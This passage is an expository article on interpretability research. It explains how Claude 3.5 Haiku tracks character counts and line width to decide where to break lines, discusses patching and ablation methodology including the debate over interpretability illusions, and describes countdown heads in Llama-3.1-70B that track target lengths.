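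These two dimensions account for 92 percent of the variation in the characters-remaining representation, whereas the character count needs six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller range of characters remaining. The model has to separate at most a few dozen of these values near the end of a line, compared with 150 possible character counts.

A single boundary head, like a single counting head, can't add this curvature. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted from this argument that there had to be others, and then found them. Their successful prediction is better evidence for the geometric account than an explanation fitted afterwards would be.

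Gurnee and colleagues call the arrangement "stereoscopic", by analogy with the way people judge depth from the slightly different views of their two eyes. They add that the heads usually come in sets of about three, with similar relative offsets, and that several layers contain such sets. Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with three countdown heads whose ranges overlap.

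The researchers compared three boundary heads. One shifts the counts forward, matching each count with a larger width. Another matches each count with an equal width. The third matches each count with a smaller width, so its best match lies beyond the end of the line.

Such a head could still be useful. In the circle example, a head tuned to eight characters past the margin would give 86 percent of its peak score at the end of the line, 38 percent with 10 characters remaining and −14 percent with 20. Its score rises steadily over the last 20 characters, so no two positions there get the same score, as they could if the peak were inside the line. The head could also help when the previous line was short. The first line of the Gettysburg passage has 34 characters and the second has 40, so the count on the second line passes the length of the first while there is still room for more text. Gurnee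 and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

### Boundary cells

Boundary heads activate a family of features that each respond to a different range of characters remaining in the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall or another edge. They also compare character-count features to place cells.

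*The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* distinguishes classical border cells, which are active close to a boundary, from boundary vector cells, which are active at a specific distance and direction from one. Researchers first identified border cells in the entorhinal cortex of rats in 2008. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* reports that boundary-driven cells in that region respond close to walls, while those in the subiculum, a neighbouring part of the brain, have a broader range of preferred distances. The features in Haiku are more like the cells in the subiculum, because they also cover a range of distances.

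In *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014) tested these cells in rats by placing an upright barrier inside a walled enclosure. Most of the cells that had been active near the outer edge also became active in a second place, as the boundary vector model had predicted. The cells also typically responded to a sheer drop as they did to a wall. Boundary heads similarly respond to the distance from a margin, wherever that margin is, so a head that reacts at a count of 42 on 50-character lines reacts at about 92 on 100-character lines.

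The analogy is weaker in other respects. Boundary vector cells represent direction as well as distance, but a line of text has only one end to approach. A rat can also see or touch a wall, while the model has to infer where the margin is.

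## How the model decides whether the next word fits

The boundary heads give Claude 3.5 Haiku an estimate of the characters remaining, but that estimate alone can't determine whether to break the line, because eight characters is enough space for some words but not others. Late in the model, other features combine the estimate with the length of the word the model is about to predict.

### The arithmetic of the aluminum prompt

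In the prompt about the element with atomic number 13, the line width is 50 and the character count is 42, so 8 characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues count ten characters for "aluminum" because they include the space before it and the period after it, which has to stay on the same line.

For atomic number 50, the answer is "tin", which needs five characters including its space and period. For atomic number 29, a variation added here for illustration, the answer is "copper", which needs eight. Each number in the table is the characters needed minus the characters remaining on the line, so a positive number means that the line must break.

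| Characters remaining | " tin." (5) | " copper." (8) | " aluminum." (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| 15 | −10 | −7 | −5 |

The row for 8 contains both kinds of case, and so does every column. In that row, an estimate of seven characters remaining, one too few, would still give the right decision for "tin" and "aluminum" but would wrongly break the line before "copper". A model could easily make this error by taking the line width from the first line of the prompt, which is 49 characters long, one short of the actual width.

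### Break predictors and break suppressors

The boundary-detecting features respond to the number of characters remaining, not to the next word, so they should be as active before "tin" as before "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues found later features that depend on both, and named them break predictors and break suppressors.

A break predictor is a feature that is active only when the likely next token is too long for the space left on the line, and it raises the probability of a newline. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential late feature is a break predictor. Its two strongest inputs are the feature for "aluminum", which draws on the model's knowledge of chemistry, and a boundary-detecting feature, which draws on its character counting.

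A break suppressor is active when the next token just fits, and it lowers the probability of a newline. In the table, it would be active at the zeros and perhaps at the small negative numbers. Suppressors are useful because a newline is generally likely near the margin. If the model tracked only the number of characters remaining, then with eight left it would have to give the newline a substantial probability even when the next word was "tin".

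Gurnee and colleagues checked what these features respond to by averaging the features' activations over many tokens, grouped by the number of characters remaining and the length of the true next token. On a grid of these two quantities, the break predictors are active on one side of the diagonal where the quantities are equal. There are several features of each kind.

Some of these features also affect the probabilities of ordinary words. For example, one break predictor and one break suppressor both lower the scores of long tokens, and the effect is stronger for longer tokens. The two features have opposite effects on the newline, but both penalize long tokens because the model may be wrong about the next word or about whether a newline comes next. If another word does follow on the same line, it must be short enough to fit.

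Break predictors are sometimes active where a newline would be wrong. Haiku's vocabulary includes markers that have no width, such as one that capitalises the first letter of the next token. "Aluminum" is therefore a marker followed by "aluminum", and a newline can't separate the two. If the word after the marker is too long for the line, a break predictor can be active on the marker, even though the newline should have come before it.

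### A flat boundary between fitting and not fitting

Gurnee and colleagues next asked how the residual stream arranges the two quantities so that a feature can compare them. At about 90 percent of the model's depth, they averaged the activations over all tokens with the same number of characters remaining, and separately over all tokens with the same next-token length. They measured that length from the next non-newline token in the text, which assumes the model always predicts this token correctly.

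In a principal component analysis of the averages for values from 1 to 15, the two sets lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Each set forms a curve that bends only moderately.

A simplified version, in which both curves are straight, shows why this arrangement makes the decision easy. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length one. If the model represents $i$ characters remaining as $i\,a$ and a next-token length of $j$ as $j\,b$, the residual stream contains the sum

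$$s_{ij} = i\,a + j\,b$$

A later component can compare the two numbers by taking the dot product of this sum with $b - a$:

$$(b-a)\cdot s_{ij} = j - i$$

The result is the number in the table above, and the line must break when that number is positive. (The paper prints the condition for a break as $i - j \ge 0$, which is the condition for a fit.) Geometrically, a plane separates the combinations that fit from those that don't. A feature from the dictionary similarly takes a weighted sum of the activations and is active only above a threshold, so one feature can respond to every case on one side of the plane.

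The plane would not exist if the model represented both quantities along the same direction. Eight characters remaining and a ten-character word would then give the same sum, 18, as ten characters remaining and an eight-character word, although the line must break only in the first case.

The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. A component can recover $j - i$ from any two directions that aren't parallel, although noise does more damage as the angle between them shrinks. Even exactly opposite directions would work for this decision, because the sum would then be the difference, but the separate values would be lost. Perpendicular directions keep both values available for other uses, such as lowering the scores of tokens that are too long for the space left.

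Break suppressors are harder to explain with a single plane. The cases where a word just fits form a strip along the diagonal, with a boundary on each side, but a threshold on a weighted sum gives only one. The bend in the curves could help, as could the boundary-detecting features, which are active only near the end of a line. Gurnee and colleagues don't work out this part of the geometry.

### How well the plane works on real text

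The researchers added each of the 15 averages for characters remaining to each of the 15 for token length, giving 225 artificial combinations. The plane separates these correctly. Averaging removes most of the variation between tokens, so the researchers also used the plane to predict whether a newline should come next at individual tokens in real data.

The reported area under the curve (AUC) is 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen place where the line should break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen place where it shouldn't. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups completely.

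With an AUC of 0.91, a threshold with the same error rate for both groups would misclassify about 17 percent of each if their scores followed bell curves of equal width. The AUC is therefore not the percentage of decisions that are correct.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the result falls short of 1. The classifier uses only three dimensions of the activations, so it misses anything the model stores elsewhere. Haiku also doesn't always predict the next word correctly. If it predicts "tin" but the document says "aluminum", the length in its residual stream is too short, and even a perfect comparison of the two quantities would give the wrong answer. The researchers don't say how much of the error comes from each source. This matters because errors caused by the classifier's missing information would be a flaw in the explanation, while the model itself would also make the errors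 caused by wrong predictions.

As with any probe, the AUC shows only that a simple comparison using the information at this depth would work fairly well. The main evidence that Haiku makes such a comparison is the break predictor in the attribution graph.

### What happens to the words that are too long

Looking at the length of the single most likely word is only an approximation to the right answer. An ideal predictor would consider every word that might come next. Suppose $P_0(w)$ is the probability that the word $w$ would have if there were no margin, $\ell(w)$ is the number of characters it needs, and $r$ characters remain. The ideal probability of a newline is then the total probability of all the words that don't fit:

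$$P(\text{newline}) = \sum_{\ell(w) > r} P_0(w)$$

The words that fit would keep their original probabilities. For example, suppose that without a margin the model gave "aluminum" 70 percent, the British spelling "aluminium" 20 percent and the symbol "Al" 10 percent. With eight characters remaining, the newline should get 90 percent and "Al" should stay at 10 percent.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku works like this by comparing its predictions at the end of a line with those for an identical prompt without newlines. The prompt without newlines has no margin, so its predictions estimate $P_0$. If the model moved the probability of every overlong word to the newline, the words that fit should have about the same probability in both prompts. The researchers found that the two distributions were "quite different" and concluded that Haiku doesn't seem to use this mechanism.

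The paper gives no figures for the difference. The comparison also has a weakness, because removing the newlines may change what kind of document the text appears to be, and with it the model's predictions for the next word. The result is evidence against an exact transfer of probability, but an approximate transfer could still occur. The features that lower the scores of long tokens already produce part of that effect.

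The difference between the ideal rule and the simpler one is largest when several next words are plausible. If the most likely word has a probability of 40 percent and fits, while three others with 20 percent each are too long, the newline should get 60 percent. The simpler rule, which considers only the most likely word, would favour staying on the line. Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study how the model handles several plausible words, or how it accounts for uncertainty in its character count.

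### Words of several tokens

The account is also incomplete for words that the tokenizer splits. Suppose "electroplating" consists of the tokens " electro" and "plating", and ten characters remain. The token " electro" needs eight characters, so it fits, but the whole word needs 15. A model that checked only the next token would start the word and run over the margin.

The capital marker is an extreme example because it has no width and always fits. When the next word is "Aluminum", the next token is the marker, so the model also has to account for the token after it to place the newline correctly. The same applies to the period after "aluminum" if it is a separate token. With nine characters remaining, the word would fit but its period would not.

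Other research suggests that the model could have the information it needs. *How Much is Left?* (2026), a study of whether models represent the remaining length of their answers, cites earlier work which found that the activations at one position can predict several later tokens. It is less clear how far ahead this works in ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers let three models continue passages from a large text collection and trained linear probes to predict the tokens that followed. The probes became steadily less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead their results overlapped with those of a baseline that uses only token frequency.

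The rest of a split word is usually only one or two tokens ahead, well inside that range. But neither study examined how a model breaks lines, so they don't show that Haiku uses such information to measure a word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the final decision must be more complex to handle words of several tokens, in ways they couldn't yet see. T-Tech's study of open models measured their newline predictions and character counts, but not how they represent the length of the next word.

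### Lines that ended early

After a newline, the model can use the comparison between space and word length in reverse, to narrow down the next word. If the line ended $c$ characters before the margin, the next word must have at least $c$ characters, because a shorter word would have fit, even with a space in front of it.

In the Gettysburg passage, the fourth line ends after "all" with three characters unused, so the next word must have at least three letters. The next word is "men", which has exactly three. In the aluminum prompt, breaking the line at 42 characters leaves eight unused, so the next word must have at least eight letters. This rules out "tin" and allows "aluminum", which has exactly eight.

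Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features in Haiku that represent how much space was left on a line when it was broken. These features help the model predict the word after the line break, but do little for the break itself, since it has already happened. As with the other newline features, the researchers identified their role by measuring their activations, here against the amount of unused space.

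Unused space at the end of a line indicates the length of the next word only if the line broke because of the margin. The last line of a paragraph or a line of verse may end early for another reason, and then the next word can have any length. In the synthetic texts, only the margin causes line breaks, so they don't show how the features behave in such cases.

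## Tests of the line-break explanation

Most of the evidence so far comes from reading Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations and weights, which shows what information the model holds and what its heads could do with it. To find out whether the model depends on this information and these heads, researchers have to change them or use the explanation to predict something they haven't yet seen.

### What would verify a circuit

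An explanation of a circuit makes three testable claims: the parts it names are enough to produce the behaviour, the model needs those parts, and the explanation predicts what happens on new inputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured how well the first two hold for a circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once.

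They measured performance as the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. This average is $F(M)$ for the full model $M$ and $F(C)$ for the circuit $C$, run with the rest of the model knocked out. $F(M)$ was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

A circuit is faithful if it alone performs as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

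A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness detects the omission by removing the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and comparing what is left:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

This should be small for every $K$. In the example, removing the circuit the researcher found leaves nothing of $C$, but the model still works because it has the other circuit.

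When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads in GPT-2 that copy the name to the end of the sentence, performance fell by only 5 percent because other heads copied the name instead. They added these backup heads to the circuit, which then passed the completeness test for random sets $K$ and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst possible sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original performance.

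Minimality asks whether each part $v$ does something. For every part there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit changed performance by at least 1 percent of the original, although for some of them the effect was small.

A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did. However, random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

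To test the third claim, they used the circuit to design sentences that should cause the model to make errors. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent before. When the added sentence instead contained the name that was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4 percent. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

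### Removing the character count

The character count in Haiku lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. If the model uses that subspace to break lines, deleting it should make the model worse at predicting newlines and have little effect on its other predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation for each character count, found the top $k$ principal components of these averages, and set the activations along them to zero in a single early layer. If the columns of $U$ are those $k$ directions, the activation $a$ becomes

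$$a_{\text{ablated}} = a - UU^\top a$$

The researchers deleted the count subspace and, for comparison, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They measured the model's loss separately where the next token was a newline and where it wasn't. Deleting the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

The random subspace is a fairly weak control. In a hypothetical residual stream of 5,000 dimensions, six random directions hold on average about 0.1 percent of a vector's squared length. The activations are known to vary along the principal components, so deleting those probably removes more. A stricter control would delete a subspace where the activations vary just as much but that represents something else. The comparison between kinds of token partly makes up for this weakness, because general damage to the model should also have raised the loss on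 ordinary words.

Another worry is that the subspace also holds things other than the count. Models can store more features than they have dimensions through superposition, in which features that are rarely active together share directions. Gurnee and colleagues accept that one shouldn't normally assume a subspace is reserved for the quantity used to find it. They think the assumption is safer here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves little opportunity for sharing.

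### Replacing one count with another

Deleting the count shows only that the model needs something in the subspace. Patching can test whether the model reads a count from it.

The researchers used the aluminum prompt, where the line holds 42 characters and the model correctly predicts a newline. They replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

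Here $\mu_{\text{original}}$ is the average over all tokens in the dataset that have the true count, and $\mu_c$ is the average over all tokens with a count of $c$. Subtracting $\mu_{\text{original}}$ and adding $\mu_c$ preserves whatever is particular to this token, including the information that element 13 is aluminum.

If the line width is 50 and " aluminum." takes up ten characters, the explanation predicts that the model will write the word when $c$ is 40 or less and break the line when $c$ is higher.

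Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of values for $c$, once with the whole average vectors and once with only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace. The six dimensions were enough to change whether the model broke the line. If the model had also relied on a copy of the count elsewhere, changing the subspace alone might have had little effect.

The researchers made the replacement in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". The attribution graph showed that the model uses position features at both tokens, so changing only the last one would have left contradictory position information. Using several layers probably helps because later heads refine the count and could restore the original value. The researchers set the count at "also" six lower than at "called". The true difference is seven, because " called" includes a space, but an error of one character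 is small compared with the early count probes' typical error of five.

### The same tests on characters remaining

The boundary heads' estimate of the characters remaining lies mostly in a two-dimensional subspace. Gurnee and colleagues repeated both tests in this subspace. As before, deleting the two dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. At the last token of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average for the true number of characters remaining with the average for another number, and this changed the probability of a newline in a controlled way.

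These results support two stages of the explanation, that the model needs the character count early on and the number of characters remaining later. They don't directly show that the model computes the second from the first through the boundary heads. To test that link, the researchers could have set the count to 20 and used the later probes to check whether the estimate of characters remaining rose from 8 to 30. They don't report such an experiment, so the evidence for the link is the attribution graph, the heads' weights and the heads' attention on real text.

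### Strings that mislead the counting heads

A surprising result came from testing the counting heads on other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline back to the previous newline attend instead to the string "@@" when there is one. When Git, a program that tracks changes to files, lists the differences between two versions of a file, each changed passage starts with a line number marker between two "@@" strings. Some of the file's own text can follow on the same line, so a model reading such a list has good reason to start counting from the "@@" instead of the newline.

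If the heads use "@@" as a starting point regardless of context, the string should also disrupt them in ordinary prose, where it has no meaning. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it in the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The insertion caused the heads to attend to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and it disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

To test whether any unusual string would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places, half repeating one character and half combining two. Before any insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most strings changed it moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. Whether the two characters were the same made no clear difference. A few strings, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", had a much larger effect, and most of these look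 like code or delimiters.

The researchers also measured how much each string diverted the heads' attention from its usual target. Strings that diverted more attention tended to change the newline probability more. The explanation predicts this correlation, but it could have other causes. For example, a code delimiter may also lead the model to treat the text as source code, which has different rules about where lines end. One could separate these two causes by inserting "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its original values. If the model then predicted the newline again, the diverted attention would have to be the cause.

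The direction of the effect also needs explaining. A head that measures a finished line from "@@" instead of from the previous newline gets a width that is too small. The current line's count would then exceed that width, which should make the model more likely to break the line. The boundary heads may respond only when the count is fairly close to the width, so a count of 42 against an apparent width of 25 would no longer trigger them. Gurnee and colleagues don't work out this step.

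A second version of the experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, and inserted "@@" in one of them. The model's answers fit a count that starts again at "@@". Here is an invented example with one line of 40 characters and another of 30:

| Where "@@" is in the 40-character line | Characters after it | Line that looks shorter if the count restarts |
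|---|---|---|
| No "@@" | – | The 30-character line |
| Characters 26 and 27 | 13 | The 40-character line |
| Characters 4 and 5 | 35 | The 30-character line |

The last row rules out a simpler explanation, that the model just picks whichever line contains "@@". Gurnee and colleagues found that when the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one. The order of the choices made no difference.

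They compare these inputs to optical illusions, in which arrowheads or converging lines make people misjudge a length, but they don't claim that the causes are the same. The inputs have a clear advantage over the ablations as tests of the explanation, because nobody edited the model's activations directly. The effect therefore can't be an artefact of putting the model into a state it never reaches by itself.

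### Can patching create the effect it measures?

Researchers disagree about that kind of artefact in subspace patching generally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change a model's output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. From an input $x$, it computes three hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output comes entirely from the third value. The first never affects the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so they call the second value dormant.

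We run the network on the input 1 and patch it along some direction with the values from a run on the input 5. The first three rows below follow their example, and the last is added for comparison.

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_3$ equally | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

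The result in the third row is misleading. The two runs differ in $h_1$, and patching along a direction that mixes $h_1$ with $h_2$ carries that difference into $h_2$. The output becomes 5, as if the patch had changed the place where the network stores its input, but this happens because the patch switches on a pathway that is always off in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names. They used optimisation to search for a single direction that, when patched, makes the model prefer the wrong name. They ran this search in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent means no preference is left.

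| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer has a small opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches work. Subspaces of 100 dimensions in the MLP had a slightly stronger version of the same problem. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned.

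Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that these directions are illusions. They see the directions as facts about how networks represent things, and argue that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations. In the toy network, they remove the disconnected part of $h_3$, the direction that everyone agrees is genuine. Patching along what remains raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by that test $h_3$ also seems to be an illusion.

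This calculation depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing part of a direction shortens the vector. Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened vector, while Makelov and colleagues first rescale it to length one. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make $h_3$ look even worse, but with rescaling, the output reaches 5 and nothing is lost. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so it doesn't help much here either. Because the network has a single output, only one direction in the hidden layer can affect it, and every patch lies along that direction once the disconnected part is removed. The toy network is therefore too small to settle whether the test works.

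Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's prediction in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table can also be misleading, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 percent even though the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so half the effect from a single direction is a lot. The two groups agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction that changes the prediction in about 70 percent of cases.

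### How far the objection applies to Haiku

The random-subspace control in Haiku tests whether deleting any subspace would do similar damage, but it doesn't address Makelov's objection. In the toy network, setting the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero for an input of 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a misleading direction can look important in an ablation too. In a large model, such a direction could easily have more effect than a random one.

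The way Gurnee and colleagues chose the subspace provides a better answer. Makelov found the misleading directions by searching for anything that would change the output, and such a search can find dormant pathways. Gurnee and colleagues derived the count subspace from the model's average activations at each count, without using the output. A dormant direction has the same value at every count, so the averages don't vary along it and it can't be part of their principal components. In the toy network, the averages for different inputs vary only along the equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_3$. Patching along this mixture gives (5, 0, 5), the state that the network reaches by itself when the input is 5.

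The patches in Haiku are also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. Every update at a token position passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can send the same signal around the patch at that position.

Finally, the weights are consistent with the patching results. Makelov and colleagues recommend checking which components write to a direction and which read from it, as they did for their residual stream direction in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues have similar evidence for the character count, because the counting heads' OV circuits write along the count probes and the boundary heads' query weights align those probes with the line width. There would be no reason to expect a dormant pathway to match both the weights that write the count and the weights that read it.

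Together these points make it unlikely that the patches in Haiku worked through an unused pathway. They don't rule out every artefact, because a patch that sets the count to 20 leaves the rest of the activations as they are on a 42-character line, and that combination may rarely or never occur with real text.

### No single heads, and no score for the circuit

Gurnee and colleagues don't report switching off any single counting head or boundary head. If some boundary heads can stand in for others, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do, removing one might change very little. Removing them one by one and then in groups would show whether each has its own function, as proposed, or they are partly redundant.

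They don't give a faithfulness score for the whole circuit either. Their figures describe parts of it, such as the $R^2$ of 0.97 for the summed output of eleven counting heads. When they call six dimensions sufficient, they mean that changing those dimensions is enough to change the prediction while the rest of the model runs normally. To test faithfulness as Wang and colleagues define it, they would have to knock out everything outside the circuit and check that the model still breaks lines correctly.

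That test would be difficult for line-breaking, because the decision to break a line also depends on the next word. One could keep the parts of the model that predict the word, knock out only the early-layer attention heads outside the circuit, and compare the scores of the newline and the word. This would at least show whether the named heads supply all the information about position that the model uses.

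The choice of prompts would matter too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for circuits that perform the name task in GPT-2, each limited to 5 percent of the model's connections. One circuit scored 0.33 on sentences with two people and −0.18 on sentences with three. In Haiku, the researchers measured the ablations over many tokens, but they made the substitutions and inserted the 180 strings only in the aluminum prompt. Substitutions at other widths would be particularly useful because, according to the explanation, the same heads work at every width.

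Researchers outside Anthropic can't run these experiments, because they have no access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights or activations. The misleading strings are an exception in principle because they require only text as input, but measuring their effect properly also requires the probability of a newline. Dunefsky and colleagues ran their patching experiments on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which anyone can download.

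## Heads that count down to a target length in Llama-3.1-70B

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has three attention heads in one layer that copy more and more information forward as the model nears the end of a text of a set length. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads, although their combined output grows as the text goes on. Like a boundary head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a countdown head compares the current position with a limit. The limit can be a number of words the user asks for or a length the model infers from earlier examples.

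### The sentence-planning task

The researchers began with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." The sentence must stop after ten words, and the ninth word has to lead into "telescope", so the model must detect that the end is near before it writes the last word.

For targets below 11 words, almost all of Llama's sentences have exactly the right length. The errors grow slowly for longer targets, and at 24 words the median error is still less than four words. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three smaller models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, also made larger errors on longer texts when they estimated the length of what they had written. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was much better at counting words than tokens.

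The tokenizer splits "10-word" into "10" and "-word". The second token is the same in every prompt, but it comes after the number, so attention heads can copy the number to it.

### Locating the requested length

To find out where the model keeps the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues patched activations from one prompt into another that asked for a longer sentence with the same last word. Here is an invented pair:

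| Words requested | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 8 | She watched the moon rise through her telescope. |
| 12 | She watched the moon rise through her grandfather's old but reliable telescope. |

The two sentences share their first seven words. The researchers used only pairs like this, in which the model's own outputs are identical until the last word of the shorter sentence. They cut the longer sentence off after the shared words, here after "her", where the model should continue with "grandfather's" if nothing is patched. They took the residual stream at "-word" in the 8-word prompt, at a single layer, and patched it into the same position in the 12-word prompt. If the model reads its target length from that position, "telescope" should become more likely, because the sentence needs only one more word to reach eight.

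Patches at "-word" began to raise the score of the final word sharply at about layer 4 and had almost no effect after layer 18. Before layer 4, the token doesn't yet hold the number, and later layers can still copy the original 12 to it. After layer 18, the words of the sentence have already received the information they use from "-word".

The steep drop suggests that much of the reading happens in layer 18. If many layers contributed equally, the effect should fade gradually as the patch moved past each one. Earlier layers may still contribute.

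These curves don't measure how often a patch would have ended the sentence early. For each prompt, the researchers rescaled the final word's score so that 0 was its lowest value across layers and 1 its highest. A patch could therefore reach 1 by making "telescope" only slightly more likely, even if another word remained more likely.

### Three heads in layer 18

The next step was to find the heads in layer 18 that read the length. For every head, Dunefsky and colleagues measured how large a vector it copied from "-word" to each later token. In the notation used earlier for attention heads, with $w$ for the position of "-word", the size of that contribution at position $i$ is

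$$\|A_{iw}\, W_O W_V x_w\| = A_{iw}\,\|W_O W_V x_w\|$$

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed this kind of measure because attention weights alone can mislead, as they do with many attention sinks.

Within one prompt, the vector at "-word" doesn't change as the sentence grows, so the second factor is constant for each head. Each head's contribution therefore rises or falls only with the attention it gives to "-word".

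Only three heads, L18H28, L18H24 and L18H30, have contributions noticeably above zero (L gives the layer and H the head). L18H28's contribution peaks relatively early in the sentence and then fades. L18H24 begins to contribute strongly around the middle, and L18H30 contributes most at the end. Their ranges overlap, like those of the boundary heads in Haiku, and their total contribution rises smoothly to a peak just before the target length.

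The researchers plotted these contributions against the fraction of the sentence completed, which lets them compare sentences of different lengths. However, a head that tracks this fraction isn't counting down in the usual sense, because at 80 percent a 10-word sentence has two words left and a 20-word sentence has four. The curves for these two sentences should coincide if the heads track the fraction and differ if they track words remaining. Dunefsky and colleagues report a consistent pattern across target lengths but don't distinguish between these possibilities.

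Llama-3.1-70B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares keys and values but has a separate query for each head. All three countdown heads belong to the same group. They compare their queries with the same key at "-word", so the differences in when they attend to it must come from their queries. The values are also the same, but each head has its own output weights and can write in a different direction. The other five heads in the group have access to the same key but take almost nothing from this token.

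The size of a head's output is weaker evidence of its importance than a demonstration that the model depends on it. A large vector may have little effect on the final prediction, or another head may cancel it. If one head writes $(3, 0)$ and another writes $(-3, 0)$, both outputs have size 3, but they sum to zero. To account for this, *Contribution Weights* (2026) measures how far each contribution points along the combined output of all the heads, so a vector that points against the total gets a negative score.

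An ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, would test the heads more directly. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) also uses the size of a head's output to measure its contribution, but separately uses ablation to measure its causal role. Dunefsky and colleagues don't report an ablation of the countdown heads, so it isn't known how much worse the model would keep to a target length without them. Their patching experiment shows that the model relies on the length stored at "-word" until about layer 18, and the three heads are the obvious candidates for reading it there.

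### Lengths that no one states

In many texts, a reader has to infer the target length from examples. Dunefsky and colleagues built prompts that contain several random strings of equal length, such as the following one. The strings are in base64, a way of writing binary data with letters, digits and a few symbols:

```
'1HjFKS35uS', 'WAZkGuTMAK', and 'syfBShDgYF'
```

Each string has ten random characters, so only its length can help the model predict where it will end. Backticks mark the start and end of each string. The researchers guessed that the model stores a string's length at the closing backtick, the first token that shows the string is complete. Haiku uses the newline at the end of a line in the same way.

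They tested this with a prompt containing three strings of the same length (30, 40 or 50 characters). At the closing delimiters of the first two, they replaced all the activations with those from a prompt whose strings had between 10 and 24 characters. They then recorded the first position in the third string at which the model's most likely next token was the closing delimiter.

For example, suppose the original strings have 40 characters and the replacements come from strings of 20. If the delimiters store the length, the model should predict that the third string ends after about 20 characters, even though the first two strings in its input still have 40. An unpatched model that did the task perfectly would predict 40, which is 20 characters away from the replacement length.

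The patched model usually came far closer to the new length than the unpatched one did. It was nearly as accurate as the model was on an ordinary prompt with short strings. The experiment tested every combination of the three long lengths and fifteen short ones five times, for a total of 225 runs.

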